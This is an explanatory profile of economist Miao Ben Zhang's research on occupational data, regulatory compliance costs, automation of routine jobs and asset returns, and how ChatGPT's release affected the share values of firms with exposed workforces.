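# Miao Ben Zhang: a finance economist's work on technology, labor and firm value

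## Training, post at USC and research program

Miao Ben Zhang is a finance economist at the Marshall School of Business of the University of Southern California (USC). Zhang's work combines asset pricing, the study of why some stocks earn more than others, with labor economics, the study of jobs and wages. Many of Zhang's papers use records of who works at a firm and what they do there to explain how the firm invests, whom it hires and how its shares perform.

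Zhang earned a BS in mathematics from Peking University in 2008, an MPhil in finance from the University of Hong Kong in 2010 and a PhD in finance from the University of Texas at Austin in 2016, according to Zhang's January 2022 CV. Zhang joined USC in 2016 as an assistant professor of finance and business economics, and USC Marshall's profile page still listed that rank at the end of October 2026. Cubist Systematic Strategies, a quantitative investment firm, gave Zhang its 2016 award for outstanding research by a PhD candidate. USC Marshall students voted to give Zhang the school's Golden Apple Award for core teaching in 2023.

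### Why a finance economist studies jobs

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and wages are among the largest costs for most firms. Shareholders are therefore affected by how wages move in a downturn and by whether the firm could replace some workers with machines. Company accounts contain little information about either. Listed companies usually report how many people they employ, but not how many are clerks, welders or engineers.

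The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government's agency for employment data, collects this information. Zhang has been a visiting researcher there since 2014, two years before finishing the doctorate, and so can use confidential records from its occupational survey. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) describes the survey, which covers about 1.2 million establishments (single workplaces such as a shop, plant or office) over a three-year cycle and tracks employment and wages in more than 800 occupations. The sample accounts on average for 62 percent of US non-farm employment. Each record also includes an industry code, a county and the parent firm's tax number, so researchers can group workplaces by firm. They can see, for example, that a company's plant in one county employs forty assemblers and six bookkeepers, and what each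 group is paid.

The survey reaches a given workplace at most once every three years and misses some workplaces of larger firms, so the data on a large company are pieced together and incomplete. Zhang is also an on-site researcher at the Census Bureau with Special Sworn Status, which requires outside researchers to swear to keep the bureau's records confidential.

Zhang uses O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation, about 22 on average, and rates how important each one is to the job. These tasks show what a machine could take over or what a law requires of the worker, which a job title alone does not. This approach treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A telemarketer, for example, calls customers, records orders and adjusts sales scripts. Software that writes scripts changes only the last of these tasks, at least at first.

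The bundle view also suggests a way to measure firms. The researcher scores every task for some property, such as whether it follows a set procedure or involves regulation, and averages the scores for each occupation. The researcher then averages the occupation scores, weighted by what the firm spends on each occupation, to get one number per firm. Much of Zhang's research consists of choosing the property and finding out what the number predicts.

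### Returns and portfolios

The stock market side of Zhang's work uses three terms from finance. The first is expected return, the average return that investors require for holding a stock, which is higher for stocks that do badly in bad times. Suppose a share in a luxury hotel chain and a share in a discount grocer will each be worth $100 in a year, on average. The hotel chain's profits collapse in recessions, while the grocer's hold up. Investors dislike losing money when their incomes are also falling, so they might pay only $92 for the hotel share but $95 for the grocer's. The hotel share then has an expected return of 8.7 percent and the grocer's 5.3 percent. A low expected return here means that the stock is safer, not that the company is bad.

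An abnormal return is the part of a stock's return that market movements do not explain. If a stock normally moves one for one with the market, and it gains 3 percent on a day when the market gains 1 percent, its abnormal return is 2 percent.

A long-short portfolio buys one group of stocks and sells another short, meaning the investor borrows those shares, sells them and buys them back later. Suppose the investor puts $100 on each side. If the first group rises 5 percent and the second rises 3 percent, the investor makes $5, loses $3 and keeps $2. If every stock had done 10 percentage points worse, the investor would have lost $5 on the first group and made $7 on the second, again keeping $2. Movements shared equally by all the stocks cancel out, so the return reflects only the difference between the groups.

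### Papers and coauthors

Zhang published two papers on automation and routine jobs in the *Journal of Finance*, in 2019 and 2021. *Generative AI and Firm Values* and a study of AI use at home extend this research on technology to the years after ChatGPT's release. Zhang's other papers cover a wider range of topics, though several share data or a coauthor with the technology papers.

The most closely related paper is a 2017 *Journal of Finance* article on company location, written with Selale Tuzel, who is also the coauthor of the 2021 paper. Some local economies are more sensitive than others to the national business cycle. Tuzel and Zhang found that wages and real estate prices in those places also move more with the cycle, with opposite effects on a firm's risk. Falling wages in a recession cushion profits, while falling real estate prices hurt firms that own their buildings. On balance,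 according to the abstract on USC Marshall's page, firms in the more cyclical areas had lower returns than their industry peers, and the effect was stronger among firms with little real estate. One would expect this pattern if the lower returns come from labor costs that fall in recessions and so make firms less risky.

In the working paper *Talent Market Competition and Firm Growth* (2024), Miao Ben Zhang, AJ Chen and Zhao Zhang study competition for skilled staff. They combined the BLS occupation records with job advertisements to measure how hard other local employers are trying to hire the kind of people a firm already has. Firms facing more of this competition invested less in capital. The effect was mainly on lagging firms and was very small for leading ones, so total US investment changed little, but industries became more concentrated.

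Zhang also studied pay in *Trading Up and the Skill Premium* (2019), written with Nir Jaimovich, Sergio Rebelo and Arlene Wong and published in the *NBER Macroeconomics Annual*. "Trading up" means households buying higher-quality goods, and the skill premium is the extra pay of more skilled workers. Zhang wrote another working paper, *The Life Cycle of Tasks within Establishments* (2022), with Jaimovich and Nicolas Vincent.

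Two other projects are about stock prices and have little to do with labor. Finance researchers have long known that shares of profitable firms tend to earn more than those of unprofitable firms, and that shares of firms that invest little tend to earn more than those of heavy investors. Both gaps, measured as returns on long-short portfolios, were weak in some periods, notably before 1980. Kilic, Yang and Zhang (2022) argue in *The cross-section of investment and profitability* that the two effects offset each other in some samples because the profitable firms are also the heavy investors, so a portfolio sorted on one trait also picks up the other. When they sorted stocks by size, investment and profitability together, the gaps reappeared. The article was published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* and appears to be the paper that Zhang's 2022 CV lists as *The Great Divorce Between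 Investment and Profitability*. Louis Yang had been Zhang's doctoral student.

The other project, with AJ Chen and Gerard Hoberg, starts from the predictions that fund managers and other institutional investors make in the press. *Wisdom of the Institutional Crowd* (2023) proposes that some mispriced stocks need more money to correct than any one investor has, and that institutions use the media to reach a common view and then trade together. A later abstract estimates that this coordination speeds the correction of longer-term mispricing by up to 34 to 62 percent. The paper measures how often institutional investors' predictions appeared in more than a million *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1980 to 2020. In 2025 Hoberg listed it as under revision for the *Journal of Accounting Research*.

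Zhang's earliest journal article, written with Eric Chang and Dragon Tang and published in 2015, is about households buying structured products in Hong Kong. These securities pay according to a formula linked to other assets, and ordinary buyers often struggle to judge them. Investors bought 8 percent more of them, on average, when the seller did not check whether the product suited the customer. The difference was larger for people with less financial knowledge, and the extra purchases tended to be products with lower returns for their risk.

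### The cost of regulatory compliance

Zhang's study of regulation with Francesco Trebbi, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the fullest use of the occupational data outside the technology papers. Trebbi and Zhang circulated a first version in 2022. Michael Simkovic, a USC law professor, later joined as a coauthor, and an earlier manuscript by Simkovic and Zhang on regulation and the entry of new firms is now retired. Bombardini, Trebbi and Zhang surveyed the field in *Measuring the Costs and Benefits of Regulation* (2024), which the *Annual Review of Economics* published in 2025. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the regulation study on 29 April 2026, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute.

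Trebbi and colleagues studied whether the cost of regulation falls mainly on small firms, large firms, or all firms in proportion to their size. Firms do not report what they spend on following rules, so the researchers inferred it from their staff. They searched the 19,636 task descriptions in O*NET for words such as "regulation" and "statutes", removed false hits by hand (the "codes" in some tasks are computer code) and kept 829 tasks. They gave each a value between 0 and 1 for how closely it relates to regulation, then averaged across each occupation's tasks, weighted by importance, to score the occupation. Compliance officers have the highest score, 0.343, meaning that about 34 percent of their working time goes directly to government rules by the strictest definition. For each firm, the researchers multiplied each occupation's score by what the firm pays the people in it and divided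 the sum by the total wage bill. By this measure, a firm with ten employees on equal pay, one of them a compliance officer and the rest with no regulatory tasks, spends 3.4 percent of its wage bill on following rules.

From 2002 to 2014, the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance under a strict definition and 3.33 percent under a broad one that includes tax work. The national total for 2014 was $79 billion under the strict definition, or $103 billion with law firms and others that sell compliance services. Under the broad definition it was $239 billion, or $289 billion with equipment. The strict total grew by about 1 percent a year in real terms, roughly half as fast as the US economy.

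Mid-sized firms bear the heaviest compliance burden. In the published abstract, Trebbi and Zhang report that the compliance share of firms with around 500 employees is about 47 percent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than that of the largest. This seems to be because large firms can afford specialists, who do the work more efficiently, while small firms are exempt from many rules and lose those exemptions as they grow.

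Small firms might instead attract fewer inspections. To separate the two explanations, Trebbi and colleagues sorted compliance tasks by whether they responded to changes in the paperwork hours that federal agencies report for their rules or to changes in those agencies' regulatory staff numbers. Of the 0.57-point gap between the smallest and the mid-sized firms, 0.55 points came from tasks tied to the rules themselves, and almost none from enforcement. The evidence on enforcement is thinner than those numbers suggest, since it covers twelve federal agencies and no state or local inspectors, and about a third of the tasks fit neither category and were split evenly between the two.

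One objection to the approach is that it gives an engineer in a ten-person firm the same score as an engineer in a corporation. The coauthors checked this against 14 million job advertisements. Within the same occupation, mid-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large ones did, so using one score per occupation probably understates the hump at mid-sized firms. As expected, the measure fell in oil and gas extraction after Congress loosened the industry's environmental rules in 2005 and rose after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. A rival index, which counts restrictive words in federal regulations, rose after the 2005 loosening. This is fairly good evidence that a firm's staffing contains information about regulation that the legal text does not.

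The estimates exclude the benefits of regulation, investments that firms gave up because of it, and fees to outside lawyers and accountants, although industry surveys put spending on outside advisers at under 9 percent of compliance costs in finance and manufacturing. Marginal Revolution's *The cost of regulatory compliance in the U.S* (2022) noted early on that these were compliance costs "narrowly interpreted". The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* reported that regulations cost the American economy $289 billion a year, but that figure is the highest of the four estimates and covers only compliance staff and equipment.

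## Routine jobs, automation and stock returns before ChatGPT

Routine-task labor means workers who follow set procedures that a machine or program can carry out, such as clerks, assembly-line workers, bank tellers and tax preparers. US employers have cut these jobs mainly in recessions. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that routine jobs made up 89 percent of all jobs lost in the 1990 recession, 91 percent in 2001 and 94 percent in 2008–2009. In *Labor-Technology Substitution*, Zhang (2019) starts from these figures and works out what they mean for shareholders. If firms automate mostly in bad times, a firm that still has many routine workers when a recession begins can cut costs by replacing them with machines, an option other firms lack.

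### The replacement option

The theory goes back to Zhang's doctoral dissertation, *Essay on labor-technology substitution and asset pricing*. In the model, a firm can do its routine work with people or with machines, and machines cost less to run. Switching interrupts production because the firm has to rearrange the plant and retrain the remaining staff. A busy, profitable firm loses much more from the interruption than a struggling one, so firms wait for a bad period to switch.

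In finance, a "real option" is an investment that a firm may make when it chooses. Earlier models dealt mostly with growth options, such as the chance to open a second plant, which increase a firm's output. Zhang's replacement option lowers the firm's costs instead, and the best time to use it is a slump.

Suppose there are two packaging companies (the numbers here are invented). Without automation, each will be worth $130 million next year if the economy booms and $70 million if it slumps, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Company A employs many clerks and packers whom machines could replace, saving a total of $25 million in wages. The changeover would cost $30 million in lost profits during a boom, when the plant is running at full capacity, but only $5 million in a slump. Company A therefore keeps its workers in a boom and automates in a slump, gaining $20 million. Company B employs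 designers and salespeople, whose work no machine can do.

Investors value money more in a slump. Suppose they will pay 42 cents today for a dollar that arrives only in a boom, and 52 cents for one that arrives only in a slump.

| | Company A (can automate) | Company B (cannot) |
|---|---|---|
| Value in a boom | $130 million | $130 million |
| Value in a slump | $90 million | $70 million |
| Average value next year | $110 million | $100 million |
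| Price today | $101.4 million | $91.0 million |
| Expected return | 8.5% | 9.9% |

Company A is worth 31 percent less in a slump than in a boom, while Company B is worth 46 percent less. Company A's extra $20 million arrives when investors most want it, so they pay a higher price for its shares and accept a lower average return.

A firm can use the option to automate only once. A company that automated ten years ago already has lower costs, but it no longer has the option to protect it in the next recession. In Zhang's model, the firms that still have routine workers are often those that did well in the past and so never had a time when switching would have cost them little.

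Having many routine workers also makes a firm riskier in one way, which offsets part of the cushion. Routine workers cost more than machines, and high running costs make profits swing more when sales rise and fall, an effect known as operating leverage.

### Testing the model

To test the model, Zhang needed to know how much of each firm's work was routine. The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a Labor Department handbook that O*NET later replaced, rates the skills that each occupation requires. Tuzel and Zhang (2018) describe the procedure in a working version of *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*. They put the ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 and compute

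routine intensity = ln(routine) − ln(abstract) − ln(manual),

where "manual" covers physical work that does not follow a set procedure, such as driving. An occupation rated 8 for routine tasks and 2 for each of the others scores ln(8/4), or about 0.69. One rated 2 for routine, 8 for abstract and 1 for manual scores −1.39. Each year, the fifth of all workers in the highest-scoring occupations count as routine. A firm's routine share is the wages it pays to these workers divided by its total wages.

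Occupations are ranked again each year, so the definition can change over time. This is also true of Zhang's public industry-level version of the measure, *Data for: Labor-Technology Substitution*, which covers 1990 to 2018. However, the ratings come from a 1991 edition of the handbook, so an occupation enters the top fifth when jobs that are more routine disappear, not when new machines become able to do its work. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2024), by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues including Zhang, introduces a new measure for generative AI, which affects cognitive work more than routine manual work.

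Zhang calculated each firm's routine share from the BLS occupation records for 1990 to 2014, then sorted the firms in each industry into fifths by that share. Without sorting within industries, the test would mostly compare firms in different industries, such as banks and oil drillers, which differ in many ways besides their routine share. Compared with others in their industry, firms with a high routine share had fewer machines, higher operating costs and higher cash flows. The model predicts the higher cash flows because a firm with strong cash flows loses more by stopping production to automate.

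Stocks of the fifth of firms with the most routine labor returned 3.9 percent a year less than stocks of the fifth with the least, and returns fell steadily from group to group as routine labor increased. The high-routine firms also had betas more than 20 percent lower. Beta measures how much a stock moves with the market, so a stock with a beta of 1.2 tends to fall 12 percent when the market falls 10 percent. When Zhang controlled for operating leverage, the difference in betas grew, as the model predicts.

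A 20 percent difference in beta would explain only part of the return gap. If the stock market earns 6 percent a year more than safe bonds, lowering a beta from 1.2 to 0.96 lowers the required return by about 1.4 percentage points. The rest could reflect protection in recessions that an ordinary beta does not capture. It could also be chance, since Zhang had to estimate expected returns from actual returns, and 25 years is a short period for that.

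The firms' behavior in downturns is more direct evidence for the option. When GDP growth was low, firms with a high routine share invested more in machines than their industry peers, especially in computers, and cut more routine jobs. The cuts were deeper at the firms that bought more machines. High-routine firms also reduced their operating costs more and lost less market value during recessions, but Zhang found no such differences in expansions. Earlier researchers had mostly used surveys of individuals, which do not link a worker to the employer's purchases of machines. Zhang believed this was the first evidence of machines replacing routine workers within firms during downturns.

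In *Workplace Automation and Corporate Liquidity Policy*, Bates, Du and Wang (2023) used a different measure, the probability that computers could take over each occupation, and found that firms with more replaceable workers held less cash. A firm that can cut its costs in an emergency needs smaller reserves. To check that automation was the reason, they used the 2011–2012 hard drive shortage in Thailand, which raised the cost of automating. An earlier version, *Workplace Automation and Corporate Financial Policies* (2021), reports that when state tax increases reduced cash flow, firms with automatable workforces invested more in equipment and software. This is close to what Zhang's model predicts, although the shock was a tax increase rather than a recession.

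### Knesl's opposite result

Knesl (2022) found a return gap of almost the same size as Zhang's, but with the opposite sign. *Automation and the displacement of labor by capital* reports that firms that lose value when technology advances earn about 4 percent a year more than others. These firms tend to have a high share of workers whom machines could displace.

Knesl's explanation is competition. Suppose ten bakeries each employ packers, and a new packing machine costs $1 million. The first bakery to buy one saves on wages and makes more profit. Once all ten have bought one, they compete on price until their customers get the whole saving, and each bakery has spent $1 million without any gain in profit. None could have refused to buy the machine, because a bakery with the old costs would lose money at the new price of bread. In the packaging example, by contrast, Company A kept everything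 it saved. Knesl's doctoral thesis, *Essays on labor and technology in asset pricing* (2019), also reports evidence from individual firms that advances in technology lead to costly automation.

A stock's tendency to fall when technology advances raises its expected return only if investors regard such times as bad. In *Displacement risk and asset returns*, Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas give a reason they might. Innovation reduces existing firms' profits and makes older workers' skills less valuable, while many of the gains go to younger people who do not yet own shares. Existing investors can therefore become poorer while the economy grows, and they want a higher return on stocks that fall at those times.

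Both mechanisms can operate because they concern different events. Zhang models a worsening economy in which the machines already exist, while Knesl models an improvement in machines that every competitor can buy. A bank with many tellers could lose less than other banks in a recession but more when online banking arrives, so the expected return on its shares would depend on both risks.

The average returns are harder to reconcile. The two studies find return gaps of 4 percent a year in opposite directions, so they must be comparing different groups of firms or different years. Zhang ranked occupations by routine intensity and compared firms within industries, while Knesl used O*NET's job classifications to measure the share of labor that could be displaced. If the direction of the gap depends on how the researcher defines a replaceable worker, the 3.9 percent figure supports the replacement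 option less strongly than the evidence on machine purchases and job cuts in recessions.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's share price moved with the growth of AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 language models. From January 2024 to April 2026, the fifth of firms with the most positive link earned about 0.6 percent a week more than the fifth with the most negative one. This is the opposite of the pattern in Knesl's data, where the firms that technology hurts earn more.

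A gap of 0.6 percent a week comes to more than 30 percent a year, far too much to be an ordinary reward for risk. Borri and colleagues note that investors may have been changing their minds during this period about which firms AI would help or harm. They also cite work by Tania Babina and colleagues, who found that firms investing more in AI have higher betas and interpreted this as a sign of growth options. Zhang's distinction between the two kinds of option implies that a firm using AI to develop new products should become riskier, while one that could still cut costs by automating should be safer.

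### Tax breaks for equipment and the jobs they change

A recession changes demand, credit and wages at once, so job cuts in recessions do not prove that cheaper machines cause firms to shed routine workers. *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs* (Tuzel and Zhang, published in 2021) provides a cleaner test by studying a tax break on equipment. The detailed figures below are from the 2018 working version.

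A US business that buys a computer normally deducts the price from its taxable income over six years, with 20 percent in the first year, 32 percent in the second and the rest over the next four. Accelerated depreciation lets the business take these deductions sooner. One form of it, Section 179 of the tax code, lets smaller businesses deduct the whole price immediately, up to a limit.

The total deduction is the same either way. At a state tax rate of 6.08 percent, the median in the sample, the owner eventually saves $60.80 in state tax on the computer. If that saving is spread over six years and discounted at 10 percent a year, it is worth about $51.70 today. Deducting everything at once is worth about $9.10 more and leaves the business with more cash in the year of the purchase.

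Congress raised the federal deduction limit from $24,000 in 2002 to $500,000 in 2010. When the first increase came in 2003, 28 states adopted it for their own taxes, so similar small businesses in different states faced different costs for the same machine. Large firms gained nothing in any state, because the deduction shrinks and then disappears as a firm's equipment spending grows. For example, with a limit of $250,000 and a phase-out starting at $800,000, a firm that spends more than $1.05 million gets no benefit.

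These ineligible firms make the comparison more reliable. A state that raises its limit may also have a stronger economy, but that should affect large firms too. In an invented example, routine jobs fall by 8 percent at eligible firms and 3 percent at ineligible ones in a state that raised its limit, and by 4 and 3 percent in a state that did not. The gap is 5 percentage points in the first state and 1 in the second, so the tax break accounts for the 4-point difference. Tuzel and Zhang made this comparison among workplaces of similar size in the same industry and year. Before 2003, computers and jobs had grown at similar rates in both groups of states.

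A $250,000 increase in a state's deduction limit led eligible workplaces to add 1.7 percent more computers a year. In a separate survey, small businesses bought more equipment but did not change their land purchases or leasing, neither of which qualifies for the deduction. The effect on jobs depended on the kind of work.

| Group of workers | Examples | Share of workforce | Effect of a $250,000 higher limit |
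|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Bank tellers, assembly-line workers | 19% | 6% fewer over three years |
| Skilled, nonroutine | Managers, engineers | About 40% | About 3.5% more |
| Unskilled, nonroutine | Drivers, janitors | About 40% | No significant change |
| All workers | | 100% | No significant change |

The average workplace in the sample had 102 employees, of whom 21 held routine jobs and 39 held skilled ones. Such a workplace would, by the estimates, lose about 1.3 routine jobs and gain about 1.4 skilled ones, leaving the total almost unchanged.

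Skilled employment rose before routine employment fell. Tuzel and Zhang tested whether the effects depended on when a state changed its limit within the three years between BLS surveys of a workplace. Skilled employment rose even when the change came in the last year, but routine employment fell only when it came in the first. This suggests that firms hired people to run the new equipment straight away and let routine workers go once it was fully working. According to the published abstract, the job cuts were delayed by up to two years.

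Cheaper machines do not have to reduce routine employment. They encourage a firm to replace routine workers, but they also lower its costs, so it may expand and need more workers of every kind. In Tuzel and Zhang's model, output from skilled labor S, routine labor R and machines K is

S^α × (R^μ + K^μ)^(β/μ).

The exponents α and β set how much output grows when the firm adds skilled labor or routine work, and a higher μ means machines can more easily replace routine workers. Routine jobs fall if β/μ is less than 1 − α. If α and β are both 0.4, for example, μ must be above two-thirds. When μ is two-thirds, a 1 percent fall in the price of machines relative to routine wages leads the firm to use 3 percent more machines per routine worker. If μ is lower, the firm's expansion adds more routine jobs than machines replace, so routine employment rises.

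This may help explain why other researchers have found job gains. Equitable Growth, a research organization, describes one such study in *Recent working paper explores connection between capital investment and labor demand*. Plants employed more people after a federal investment tax incentive, and employment rose more at plants that also added robots. Average pay fell, partly because the plants hired more young workers and more people without a college education. Tuzel and Zhang studied mostly small businesses across many industries, where expansion may have been weaker.

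Their estimates are also large for such a small tax break. A business that used the whole extra $250,000 would gain only about $2,300 in today's money from the state deduction, which seems too little to change the jobs of two or three people. Small firms that struggle to borrow may care more about the extra cash in the first year than about the total saving. Tuzel and Zhang warn against assuming that larger tax changes would have proportionally larger effects. Their comparison also leaves out jobs at the out-of-state companies that make the equipment.

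The tax break shifted work at eligible firms from tellers and assemblers to managers and engineers. Supporters often present such tax breaks as a way to create jobs, but a government that looked only at total employment at eligible firms would see no effect. Total wages at these firms rose at first, as they hired skilled staff, and later fell relative to those at ineligible firms as routine jobs disappeared, so an early review would make the policy look better than a later one. Even a count by type of job would show little about what happened to the workers, because the data track positions rather than people. One fewer routine job could mean that a teller moved to a better job or never worked again.

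## How the release of ChatGPT changed the value of firms

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It drafts letters and computer code, so it can do parts of many office jobs. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Zhang, with Andrea Eisfeldt and Gregor Schubert of UCLA, measured how much of each listed company's work the technology could speed up. They then compared how the companies' shares performed after the release.

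Eisfeldt and colleagues posted the first version in May 2023, and Bledi Taska, then at the job-data company Lightcast, joined as a coauthor later that year. The figures below are from the latest full text, which has data up to the third quarter of 2024. The paper may be close to publication. Moderating a talk by Schubert in May 2026, Sudheer Chava of Georgia Tech said that one of Schubert's papers was forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*, but he didn't say which one (transcript of the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2*, 2026).

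### Scoring tasks, jobs and companies

Eisfeldt and colleagues began with the 19,265 task descriptions in O*NET. They gave each one to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, together with the occupation's title, two worked examples and a scoring guide that Tyna Eloundou and coauthors had developed with OpenAI. The model gave each task one of three scores:

- 1 if ChatGPT alone would at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality
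- 0.5 if that would require extra software built on top of ChatGPT
- 0 otherwise

About 14 percent of tasks scored 1 and another 22 percent scored 0.5. A telemarketer's task of adjusting sales scripts scored 1. A paralegal's search for facts and law scored 0.5, because ChatGPT could not look up current information at the time. Connecting an air conditioner scored 0.

As in the regulation study, the researchers averaged the scores by occupation (923 in all) and then by firm, but they weighted occupations by number of employees instead of pay:

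occupation score = sum of its task scores ÷ number of tasks

firm score = sum of (share of employees in the occupation × occupation score)

The employee numbers are for March 2022 and come from Revelio Labs, which collects LinkedIn profiles and other résumés. Here is the calculation for an invented heating company with two occupations.

| Occupation | Task scores | Occupation score | Share of staff |
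|---|---|---|---|
| Sales agents | Write sales letters 1, find customers online 0.5, visit homes 0, take meeting notes 1, check payment records 0.5 | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 | 40% |
| Installers | Connect units 0, test for leaks 0, lift equipment 0, clear the site 0, write service reports 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 | 60% |

The company scores (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.30, or 30 percent, a little below the average listed firm's 35 percent.

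The scoring guide lists what language models can do, so the model doing the scoring doesn't have to judge that itself. It only has to match tasks to the listed capabilities, as a research assistant would. When research assistants scored a sample of the tasks, their scores mostly matched the model's, and differed more often from one assistant to another than the model's did from one run to another.

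The average score is 40 percent in white-collar occupations and 9 percent in blue-collar and service ones. Telemarketers (96 percent) and proofreaders (95 percent) score highest, while stonemasons, tailors and 130 other occupations score zero. Better-paid occupations tend to have higher scores. Among the 100 largest US companies, IBM has the highest score (49 percent) and Starbucks the lowest (12 percent). Industry explains only 31 percent of the differences between firms. For example, 3M, a manufacturer, has the same score as Microsoft.

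Some of the industry averages look too high. Textile mills score 42 percent, level with data processing, and agriculture scores 39 percent. Office staff are probably more likely than machine operators to have a LinkedIn profile, so the data may include too many of them.

The four coauthors also wrote about the work for investors in *Barron's*, under the headline "Generative AI Will Reshape the Workforce. These Companies Are Most Exposed." In the paper, "exposed" means only that the technology could speed up much of a firm's work, though readers of the headline could easily take it as a warning. The shares of the most exposed firms did better than others after ChatGPT's release.

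### Share prices after the release

On the day before the release, Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted stocks into five groups by exposure. They followed the groups through 14 December 2022, when Twitter users were still mentioning ChatGPT about 50,000 times a day. Larger companies count for more in each group's return. The Artificial-Minus-Human (AMH) portfolio buys the most exposed group and sells short the least exposed.

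| Exposure group | Average daily return, adjusted for the market |
|---|---|
| Lowest ("Human") | −0.23% |
| Second | −0.05% |
| Third | +0.07% |
| Fourth | −0.03% |
| Highest ("Artificial") | +0.21% |
| AMH portfolio | +0.44% |

Over eleven trading days, the gap between the most and least exposed firms comes to about 5 percent, the figure given in the abstract by Eisfeldt and colleagues on the National Bureau of Economic Research's site. Slightly more than half of the gap came from the least exposed firms falling behind the market, and the three middle groups differed little. The test compares firms with one another, so it does not measure whether ChatGPT made companies as a whole more valuable. The stock market fell during those two weeks.

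The main estimate was about 0.4 percent a day in the first version, from May 2023, and has changed little since. Eisfeldt and colleagues again found about 0.4 percent when they revised the paper that November, and Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) put it at 0.44 percent in *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*. The gap between firms in the same industry has shrunk more, from about 0.4 percent a day in the first version to 0.3 percent in the latest, perhaps partly because the coauthors now sort firms within an industry into three groups instead of five. In the first version, the more exposed firms did better than their peers in finance and manufacturing but worse in real estate and leasing.

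Two weeks is a short window, and other news also moved share prices. On the day ChatGPT came out, the chair of the Federal Reserve signaled smaller interest rate rises, which tend to help technology shares. Without technology companies, the AMH return was still 0.38 percent a day after adjusting for the market and four other traits that often predict returns, such as company size and profitability. One-week and three-week windows gave similar results, and the gap was not significant just before or after the event. The interest rate news could still explain part of the result if office-heavy firms are more sensitive to rates than other firms in their industry.

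A company may also gain from AI because of what it sells. Nvidia has a highly exposed workforce, but it also makes the chips that AI runs on. To separate the two effects, Eisfeldt and colleagues used four measures of product exposure:

- a language model's reading of the firm's annual report
- the number of AI terms in that report
- a Goldman Sachs list of companies likely to profit soon from AI
- the share of employees with AI skills

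The standard deviation of workforce exposure, a measure of how much firms typically differ, was about 8 percentage points. A firm one standard deviation more exposed earned 1.7 percentage points more over the two weeks. The difference was 1.4 points when the researchers compared firms within industries and accounted for all four product measures, so product exposure does not seem to explain the result.

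The gains went mainly to firms with useful data. The researchers had the language model score each annual report from 0 to 3 for signs of data that generative AI could use, such as records of past customer service calls. At firms that scored 0, workforce exposure had no detectable effect on returns. With each step up the scale, the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure grew by about 1.7 points.

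This finding matters because Knesl argues that competition passes the savings from new machines on to customers. An insurer with thirty years of claims records may be able to keep some of what it saves with ChatGPT, because a new rival can subscribe to ChatGPT too but cannot buy those records.

### Profits, or something else?

A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they accept a lower return. Paul Whelan of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who discussed the paper at a conference there in 2025, asked which of these had happened and whether the change was permanent. He also cited a theory by Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in which uncertainty alone raises a firm's value. If profits are certain to grow by 4 percent a year, they will be 2.2 times as large after 20 years. If they are equally likely to grow by 8 percent every year or not at all, they will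 be 2.8 times as large on average. A technology that makes the future less predictable could therefore push up share prices without raising expected growth.

Whelan advised the coauthors to rely less on noisy returns and more on analysts' forecasts. The paper reports that after the release, analysts raised their forecasts of 2023 earnings per share by $0.11 more, or 2.6 percent, for a firm one standard deviation more exposed. Their revenue forecasts did not change significantly, which suggests that they expected lower costs. Reported gross profits also rose, by 0.13 percent of assets per quarter. These results support the profit explanation for the first year or two, but the changes in forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

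The coauthors roughly calculate that the new forecasts would justify a 6.7 percent rise in firm value, about four times the 1.7 percent that investors added. The two numbers cover different periods, because the forecasts run to May 2023, when analysts had also seen GPT-4. The calculation is also too uncertain to confirm the size of the stock market's reaction.

Whelan also suggested studying more events. The AMH portfolio rose again in early March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, and by the end of that month it had gained over 9 percent since ChatGPT's release. The coauthors could not repeat their test on GPT-4, because investors already knew it was coming.

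### Core and supplemental tasks

Generative AI could raise profits by replacing workers or by making them more productive. Eisfeldt and colleagues took no position on which was happening in the first version of their paper, but by October 2023 they were presenting evidence of replacement. They relied on O*NET's division of each occupation's tasks into core tasks, which are essential to the job, and supplemental tasks.

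Correcting errors is a core task for proofreaders, so a publisher needs fewer of them if software does it. Writing maintenance manuals is a supplemental task for architects. If software does that, architects have more time to design buildings and win contracts, and may become more valuable to the firm, provided there is enough demand for their work.

For each occupation, the coauthors calculated

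supplemental share = sum of scores on supplemental tasks ÷ sum of scores on all tasks.

If note-taking and checking payment records are supplemental tasks for the heating company's sales agents, the agents' supplemental share is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 50 percent. The average across occupations is 23 percent.

Eisfeldt and colleagues compared job postings up to August 2023 and hourly wages up to October 2023 with those from before the release. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in occupational exposure, about 21 percentage points, relative to less exposed occupations.

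| Where the exposure comes from | Job postings | Hourly wages |
|---|---|---|
| Each occupation's actual mix of tasks | −8% | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Core tasks only | −14% | −1.4% |
| Supplemental tasks only | +8% | +1.8% |

The paper's introduction gives the average wage fall as 0.6 percent, which does not match its results table. Either way, the evidence for an average effect on wages is weak, and the difference between core and supplemental exposure is much clearer.

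Technology companies were cutting staff in 2023 for other reasons, which could have reduced job postings for programmers and similar occupations. To account for this, the researchers compared occupations within the same firm and month and found the same pattern.

Firms cut hiring much more than they cut staff. At a firm one standard deviation more exposed, postings for highly exposed occupations fell by 11 percent, but employment in them fell by only 0.6 percent by the end of 2023. A firm can withdraw a job posting in a day, but its workforce shrinks slowly if it only stops replacing people who leave.

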